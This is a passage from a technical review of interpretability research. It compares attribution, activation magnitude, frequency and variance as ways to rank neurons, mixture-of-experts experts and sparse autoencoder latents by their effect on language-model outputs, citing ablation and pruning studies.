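Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between zero and the neuron's activation, then multiplies that average by the activation. It takes more computation because each point needs its own backward pass. For one neuron ablated alone, the result approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. In the example, 10 evenly spaced points give 0.46 and 100 points give 0.67.

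Arora and colleagues instead changed how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. In Swish, for example, they hold the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) at its value on the current input. They do the same with the normalisation divisor and the attention weights, so a single backward pass is enough.

They tested the method on how Llama 3.1 8B chooses the correct form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons at each position, then mean-ablated all but the top-ranked ones and measured the model's preference for the correct verb on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and ablating only those neurons removed almost all of it. Ranking by integrated gradients with 10 backward passes required more neurons for the same result.

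This is strong evidence that attribution can find the neurons behind one narrow kind of behaviour. However, the study compared two attribution methods with each other, not with rankings by activation frequency or size. Some of the 200 neurons might also be easy to find by activation size.

### Choosing neurons for each token

Song, Yin and colleagues compared attribution with magnitude at equal sparsity in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (MLSys 2026). For each token, they ranked the units in each layer by a score, kept a fixed share and set the rest to zero. They graded the model's answers to TruthfulQA questions with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. The table gives results for Phi-2 with units zeroed only in the MLP blocks, and for Llama-3-8B with units zeroed in both MLP and attention layers.

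| Share kept | Phi-2: size | Phi-2: attribution | Phi-2: corrected | Llama: size | Llama: attribution | Llama: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.1 | 17.6 | 27.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 24.2 | 17.3 | 31.5 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
| 60% | 23.2 | 21.9 | 35.8 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| 80% | 24.3 | 24.3 | 37.5 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 27.8 |
| 100% | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

Plain attribution did worse than activation size at all these levels in Llama, and in Phi-2 it was clearly ahead only when the model kept 20 percent of its neurons. Song and colleagues blame interactions between layers. Deleting neurons in one layer changes the activations and slopes in later ones, so scores computed on the intact model no longer apply.

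Their remedy is to add a correction to the score:

corrected score = g × a + ½ × |a| × G

G is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes in the layer. The paper derives |a| × G as an upper limit on the error that deleting the neuron can cause in later layers' scores. The factor of ½ comes from the distribution of errors measured in Phi-2.

On any one token, G is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction is proportional to the size of each neuron's activation. The score that did best therefore combines attribution and magnitude, and magnitude may dominate. Each layer of Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons. If their slopes were about equally steep, G would be about 100 times any one slope, and the correction would be about 50 times the attribution term. The ranking would then be almost the same as ranking by size. But the corrected score did much better than size, so either a few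 neurons must have far steeper slopes than the rest, or the two methods must have differed in some other way.

The results for magnitude are also surprisingly poor. In Llama, ranking by magnitude scored 18.7 with 70 percent of the units kept but only 15.0 with 90 percent kept. When Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in the same model by magnitude, its perplexity hardly changed. Both results can be right, because perplexity on given text is a less demanding test than writing whole answers, and Song and colleagues removed entire attention heads. But the size of attribution's lead here may not hold in other set-ups.

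The corrected score did not always lead either. When Phi-2 wrote headlines for news articles, ranking by size did slightly better with 40 or 50 percent of the units kept, though all the scores on that task were low. Slope measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, which is of little use without knowing how active the neuron is. Ranking by slope alone was the worst method in Llama at nearly every level, with a BLEU score of 0.9 when the model kept 40 percent of its units.

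Song and colleagues measured the combined contribution of many units by deleting them together on individual tokens, and did not test frequency. A neuron has no frequency on a single token, where it is either active or inactive. Ranking by frequency would mean deleting the same neurons on every token, which would put frequency at a severe disadvantage.

### Weight alignment and activation variance

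A neuron can also contribute to another neuron's activation. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, took each MLP neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B as a target and ranked everything upstream of it, meaning the neurons and attention units in earlier layers. With r for the target's input weights, v for an upstream unit's output vector and ĉ for its activation divided by the normalisation divisor, the score is

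relevance = (r · v)² × variance of ĉ

The first factor measures the alignment between the two units' weights, and the second measures how much the upstream unit's activation varies. Mean ablation of one upstream unit changes the target's weighted sum by (r · v) times the deviation of ĉ from its mean, so relevance equals the mean squared change. The score is less exact when many units are ablated together, because their activations can be correlated.

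Knittel and Pfister kept the upstream units with the highest relevance for each target and replaced the direct contributions of all the others with their averages. They then tested how well the altered sum separated tokens where the target was active (activation above 0.5) from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Keeping the top 5 percent of units gave scores above 0.9 in most layers, while keeping a random 25 percent gave roughly 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

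Ranking by alignment alone came close to the full score in three of the GPT-2 models, but ranking by variance alone was much worse in all five models. Knittel and Pfister suggest that the upstream units in those three models differ little in variance, so the order depends mostly on alignment. Using variance along with alignment clearly improved the ranking in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen, where the units probably differ more in variance.

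Variance gives each upstream unit a single value, so it selects the same units for every target, whereas alignment is specific to the target. A strongly varying neuron may matter a great deal to one later neuron and not at all to another, so no single measure of its activity can be right for both. The main experiment measured direct effects on a target neuron, not contributions to the model's output. When Knittel and Pfister applied their selections in all layers at once, perplexity hardly changed with 75 percent of the connections kept, but alignment's advantage over variance narrowed as they kept fewer. They did not test frequency separately, although variance partly reflects it.

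In a small, exploratory LessWrong study of Gemma-2-2B, influential neurons had more sharply peaked activations than others, which is weak evidence in favour of activation magnitude. But influence was measured with an attribution score that automatically rises with activation size. Ablating the same neurons would be a better test.

### Routing frequency in mixture-of-experts models

The largest direct comparison of frequency and magnitude comes from pruning whole experts. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) compares three scores. The first is the number of tokens the router sends to an expert. The second is the total length of the expert's output vectors over those tokens, which is the number of tokens times the average length. The third, which the paper proposes, is the average length over the same tokens, with each output weighted by the router's gate value (the share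 of the layer's output that the router assigns to the expert). These correspond to a neuron's frequency, mean size and conditional magnitude. The table gives average scores on coding problems, in percent, after removing a quarter or half of the experts in each layer without retraining.

| Model | Intact | Removed | Frequency | Total size | Weighted conditional size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8 | 25% | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
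| Qwen3-30B | 55.8 | 50% | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 25% | 55.0 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 50% | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 25% | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 50% | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 25% | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 50% | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

With a quarter of the experts removed from the smallest model, the three scores did equally well. With half removed from the two largest models, ranking by frequency nearly destroyed their ability to write code, while ranking by weighted conditional size reduced their coding performance by less than 2 points. The third score drops the token count used in the second and adds the gate value, so the table does not show how much each change helped. An expert also contains many neurons, and when an expert is removed, the router sends its tokens to another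 expert, which makes removal a milder intervention than zero ablation.

A score without frequency did surprisingly well, since the benchmarks measure overall performance and an expert that handles few tokens has few chances to affect it. The length of the answers may explain this. If a model needs some expert on one token in 200, and those tokens are spread at random, the chance that it needs the expert at least once is 63 percent in an answer of 200 tokens and 99 percent in one of 1,000. A single wrong token can break a program, so errors on a small share of tokens can make many answers fail.

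Multiple-choice questions, which the model answers without writing any text, provide a partial check on whether long answers explain frequency's deficit. With half of GLM-4.5-Air's experts removed, accuracy on these questions was 52.1 percent for frequency, 51.1 for total size and 55.4 for weighted conditional size, so the large deficit that frequency had on coding mostly disappeared. But with half the experts removed from the two largest models, frequency was still far behind, at 50.6 percent against 69.2 in Qwen3-Coder and 43.9 against 64.3 in Kimi-K2. Long answers can therefore explain only part of the deficit.

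## Frequency and magnitude in sparse autoencoder latents

Many researchers study language models through units other than neurons, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations on a token, x, as a sum of a few active components:

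x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a constant b plus a sum of components called latents. Each latent contributes f × d, where its activation f is zero or positive and changes from token to token. The direction d and the constant b stay fixed after training. An MLP block's output is the same kind of sum, so latents have frequencies and magnitudes in the same sense as neurons. A researcher can ablate a latent by subtracting f × d from the model's activations.

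Latents differ widely in how often they activate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 33.5 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on the average token, so the average latent was active on less than one token in 100,000. About 65 percent did not activate on any token in a sample of 10 million. In other SAEs, some latents are active on up to half of all tokens. Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's activation by the length of its direction, which removes the arbitrary scale and makes magnitudes easier to compare than they are for neurons.

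### Frequent latents are also strong

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated latents one at a time in Google's Gemma-2-2B and measured the resulting change in the model's prediction at the same token, using KL divergence. The median length of the removed vector rose from 3.60 in the rarest tenth of latents to 14.76 in the most frequent tenth. Neurons A and B have the opposite pattern, since the one that activates more often does so more weakly. Frequency and size are correlated in this SAE, so an apparent effect of one may be due to the other.

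Some of this link may come from the choice of tokens. Noël measured each latent where it was most strongly active, so the lengths are closer to peak activation than to conditional magnitude. A latent that is active more often has more chances to reach a high peak. If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of 10 averages 2.9 and the largest of 1,000 averages 7.5. Two latents with the same conditional magnitude could therefore differ by a factor of 2.6 in this measurement.

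### One dataset, two signs

Noël then compared the rarest tenth of latents with a control group of similar frequency, taken from an untrained SAE with random directions. One group had 40 latents and the other had 35. Each ratio below is the median over all pairs of one trained and one control latent.

| Measure of effect | Trained / control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
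| KL divergence / length of removed vector | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

Ablating the rare latents has a smaller total effect than ablating random directions, but a larger effect per unit of length removed. For example, suppose ablating a rare latent removes a vector of length 4 and causes a KL divergence of 0.020, while ablating a control latent removes a vector of length 10 and causes a divergence of 0.030. The rare latent has two thirds of the control's total effect, but its effect per unit of length is 0.005, compared with 0.003 for the control. Dividing the two published ratios suggests that the control vectors were about 2.5 times as long as the rare latents' vectors.

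The raw divergence measures how much the prediction depends on the latent at its actual strength, which a researcher needs to know to explain the prediction or decide whether the latent can be removed. The divided figure measures how sensitive the model is to a change of fixed length in the latent's direction. It is more useful for steering, where a researcher changes the model's behaviour by adding a chosen multiple of a direction. Both figures leave out the tokens where the latent is inactive, so neither is an average contribution.

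Once effects were divided by length, frequency did not predict them in either the trained or the untrained SAE, and Noël concludes that size explained the apparent influence of frequency. But dividing by length fully corrects for size only if the effect is proportional to length. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so a vector four times as long would still have four times the effect per unit of length. If that holds here, the lack of a link with frequency would mean that the model is less sensitive to the directions of frequent latents. Dividing by the squared length instead would raise the second ratio to about 4.2, so the reversal would remain.

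The samples are small, and the upper end of the first interval is close to 1. Noël withdrew five earlier claims during the project and regards any result from a single text sample as provisional. Medians also provide little information about the most influential latents, which could be mostly rare or mostly frequent without changing the median much. In samples of 300 latents from each of nine published SAEs, the top 5 percent accounted for 36 to 73 percent of the total effect.

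### Variation from token to token

A latent's effect also varies between the tokens on which it is active. To measure this, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, changing at most one training choice in each, so each latent started with the same direction in all six. Noël then measured the effect of ablating each of 200 latents at up to six tokens in each SAE and divided the variance among its sources.

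| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Latent | 16.9% |
| SAE | 3.2% |
| Combination of latent and SAE | 12.5% |
| Token | 67.4% |

Repeating an ablation on the same text gives nearly the same result, so the last row is not measurement noise. Frequency and conditional magnitude each give a latent one number. Even a perfect score of this kind, calculated separately for each SAE, could explain only the first three rows, which total 32.6 percent.

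A score that changes with the token could in principle do better, but activation size appears to be a poor basis for one. Size, rank among the latent's measured activations, and position in the text together explained only 0.5 percent of the variation between tokens, so the largest of a latent's strongest activations was not reliably the one that mattered most.

This result covers a narrow range of activations, because Noël measured each latent only at the six or fewer tokens where it was strongest, while the median latent was active at 103 tokens in the sample. If 103 activations were drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the largest would average about 5.2, the sixth largest about 2.9, and the smallest close to zero. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, it would vary about threefold within the top six and by a factor of thousands over all 103. Activation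 magnitude could therefore predict effects well over the full range and still explain almost nothing within the top six. Oikarinen and Weng measured the full range for channels in ResNet-50 and found that the inputs with the highest activations had more impact than the rest.

The 67.4 percent figure also comes from an early design that Noël has since replaced. Each SAE selected its own tokens, so differences between SAEs were mixed with differences between tokens. On a larger text sample, with all six SAEs measured at the same tokens, the combined latent-and-SAE share fell from 7.6 percent to zero. The reliability coefficients for the newer design imply that the token still accounted for roughly half of the variance.

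A latent often peaks on different tokens in different SAEs. Any two of the six had the same strongest token for only 13.9 percent of latents, compared with 3.5 percent by chance. Between pairs of published SAEs for the same model, the strongest token was the same for 30 to 48 percent of matched latents. Peak activations, and any effects measured at the peak, therefore depend partly on which SAE a researcher uses.

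A latent's direction predicted its effect better. Noël calculated how unevenly each direction would raise and lower the logits of different tokens if it reached the output layer unchanged. In a published SAE, this unevenness had a rank correlation of 0.375 with the effect of ablating the latent. The most influential latent promoted the letter "k" and had 12 times the effect of the second most influential. Noël could not explain why the correlation was much weaker in later layers, even though directions there pass through fewer layers before the output.

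### The most active and the most influential

Activation size can also be used to rank the latents active on a single prompt. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", ablated each active latent one at a time, and measured the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores.

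Ranking latents by activation size missed some that were essential steps in the reasoning. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and one for California was 97th, yet both were among the five with the largest effects. When the question was instead about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, the Lakers latent still had a large effect but the California latent did not. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. In their case studies, the correlation between attribution and ablation was 0.8.

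In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on many prompts. They used questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly, each about a short passage. For each question, they chose the latents with either the highest average activation or the highest average attribution and set them to zero on every token. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the reference exactly.

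| Latents set to zero | Most active | Highest attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

A latent's average activation over a passage combines how often it activates and how strongly. This average was much worse than attribution at finding the latents behind an answer, partly because attribution uses the gradient of that particular answer. But it did identify latents the model could do without. Deleting the same numbers of the least active latents left at least 98 percent of answers correct.

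Removing a larger vector from a model's activations can affect its output less than removing a smaller one. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by a statistic based on how activations vary with the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long as the top-ranked latent's.

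Guo and colleagues also explain why mean activation is an especially poor guide for rarely active latents. With a for the activation and g for the slope of the output, the average attribution splits into two parts:

average(a × g) = average(a) × average(g) + covariance(a, g)

The covariance is positive if the slope tends to be higher on tokens where the latent is active. It can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of the slope and the activation. Neuron C's activation never varies, so its covariance is zero. A's standard deviation equals its mean of 0.1, while B's is 1.41, or 14 times its mean. For a unit like B, the covariance can therefore be much larger than the first part, and the unit's effect depends mainly on how the model responds on the few tokens where it fires, which mean activation doesn't measure.

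Guo and colleagues used several methods to choose up to ten latents per task in four models, then ablated them on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation with the output. This remained true after they divided the effects by the length of the change, so attribution was not simply selecting longer vectors.

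Steering experiments also distinguish what activates a latent from what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave latents in Gemma 2 models two scores. The first measures whether the tokens a latent promotes match the text that activates it, and the second measures whether those tokens match the latent's effect on generated text. Latents with a high second score were much better for steering, while those with a high first score were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

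### Latents that are active much of the time

SAE training rewards sparse activity, so a latent that is active on a third of all tokens may look like a training failure. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes penalizing such latents. One commenter objected that they might represent something in the model that is active most of the time, in which case splitting them into rarer latents would make the SAE less faithful, even if it became easier to interpret.

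A few frequently active latents can account for much of an SAE's activity. Suppose 1 percent of latents are active on 30 percent of tokens and the rest on 0.1 percent. The frequent ones then produce about three quarters of all activations, but a random sample of 100 latents would contain only one of them on average. For this reason, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that the average interpretability of randomly sampled latents can be misleading.

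Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether frequent latents come from the model or from the training of the SAE. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, they removed all the directions that the dense latents represented and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer latents, dense latents appeared again. Something in the model's activations along the dense latents' directions therefore leads SAEs to learn dense latents.

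Some dense latents may not be useful. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues interpret each pair as one quantity that can be positive or negative, split between two latents because a latent's activation can't be negative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also found opposite pairs among the most frequent latents in GPT-2 small, but the rarer member of each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that the rarer latent only cancels unwanted activations of the other, because training is imperfect. The retraining experiment does not rule this out, because the same training method could make the same mistake whenever those directions are present.

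Ablation gives more direct evidence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues examined latents aligned with directions to which the output layer is almost insensitive, the kind that entropy neurons write to. Three quarters of these latents were dense. Removing the information along some of them changed the entropy of the model's predictions far more than doing the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. In one case, most of the change depended on the final normalisation. Ablating others had a negligible effect on entropy.

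Some dense latents seem to represent different things in different texts. In one text, a pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering with 11 such pairs moved the model's continuations towards whatever each latent had been active on earlier in the same text. A language model judged the result unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. Someone who read only a latent's strongest activations across a whole corpus could easily conclude that it was noise.

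Other dense latents have simpler roles, such as tracking position in a sentence or promoting words that start with a certain letter. In GPT-2 small, one latent that was active on about 30 percent of tokens marked the first position and most often had an activation between 14.6 and 14.8. Its activation was nearly constant, so the exact value probably carried little information. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

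Frequent latents are also less likely than rare ones to survive the pruning of a model's weights. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on models before and after pruning and looked for latents with matching directions. After they removed the smallest 30 percent of weights from Gemma 3 1B, 76.0 percent of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequent fifth. Yet ablating the 100 best-preserved latents had about the same effect on the model's output as ablating the 100 worst-preserved ones. This is weak, indirect evidence that frequency does not predict effect, because the researchers measured the output only at the last token of each of 64 passages. A rare latent would seldom be active near enough to that token to affect it.

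### From latents to neurons

As with latents, frequency and size can be confounded in neurons, and dividing by the length of the removed vector can reverse a comparison between neurons. The split between mean activation and covariance also applies directly to neurons. A neuron's effect probably varies greatly between tokens too, because it depends on how the rest of the model uses the vector and how certain the model's prediction already is.

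The finding that frequent latents are strong may not apply to neurons. SAE training pushes the model to use few latents at a time, which affects both how often and how strongly each is active, whereas ordinary training doesn't push neurons this way. The recurring GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied, for example, followed B's pattern. Latents also differ from individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues sampled latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that, for 82 percent of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the latent's.

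A latent's direction can combine the outputs of many neurons and attention heads. Ablating the latent removes their combined contribution, while ablating one neuron removes only part of it, which may be too small to measure. A latent can therefore have a large effect even if each neuron that contributes to it has a tiny one.

Frequently active neurons may also differ from frequently active SAE latents. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so one neuron can represent what an SAE splits between two opposite latents. If each latent is active on 30 percent of tokens and the two are never active together, a single neuron representing both would be active on 60 percent.

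Neurons are part of the model, whereas latents depend on how the SAE was trained. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and could match fewer than 4 percent of the latents one to one. Two researchers who study the same neuron on the same text will agree on how often it activates and on which token it peaks. They still need to measure its effect on more than that token.
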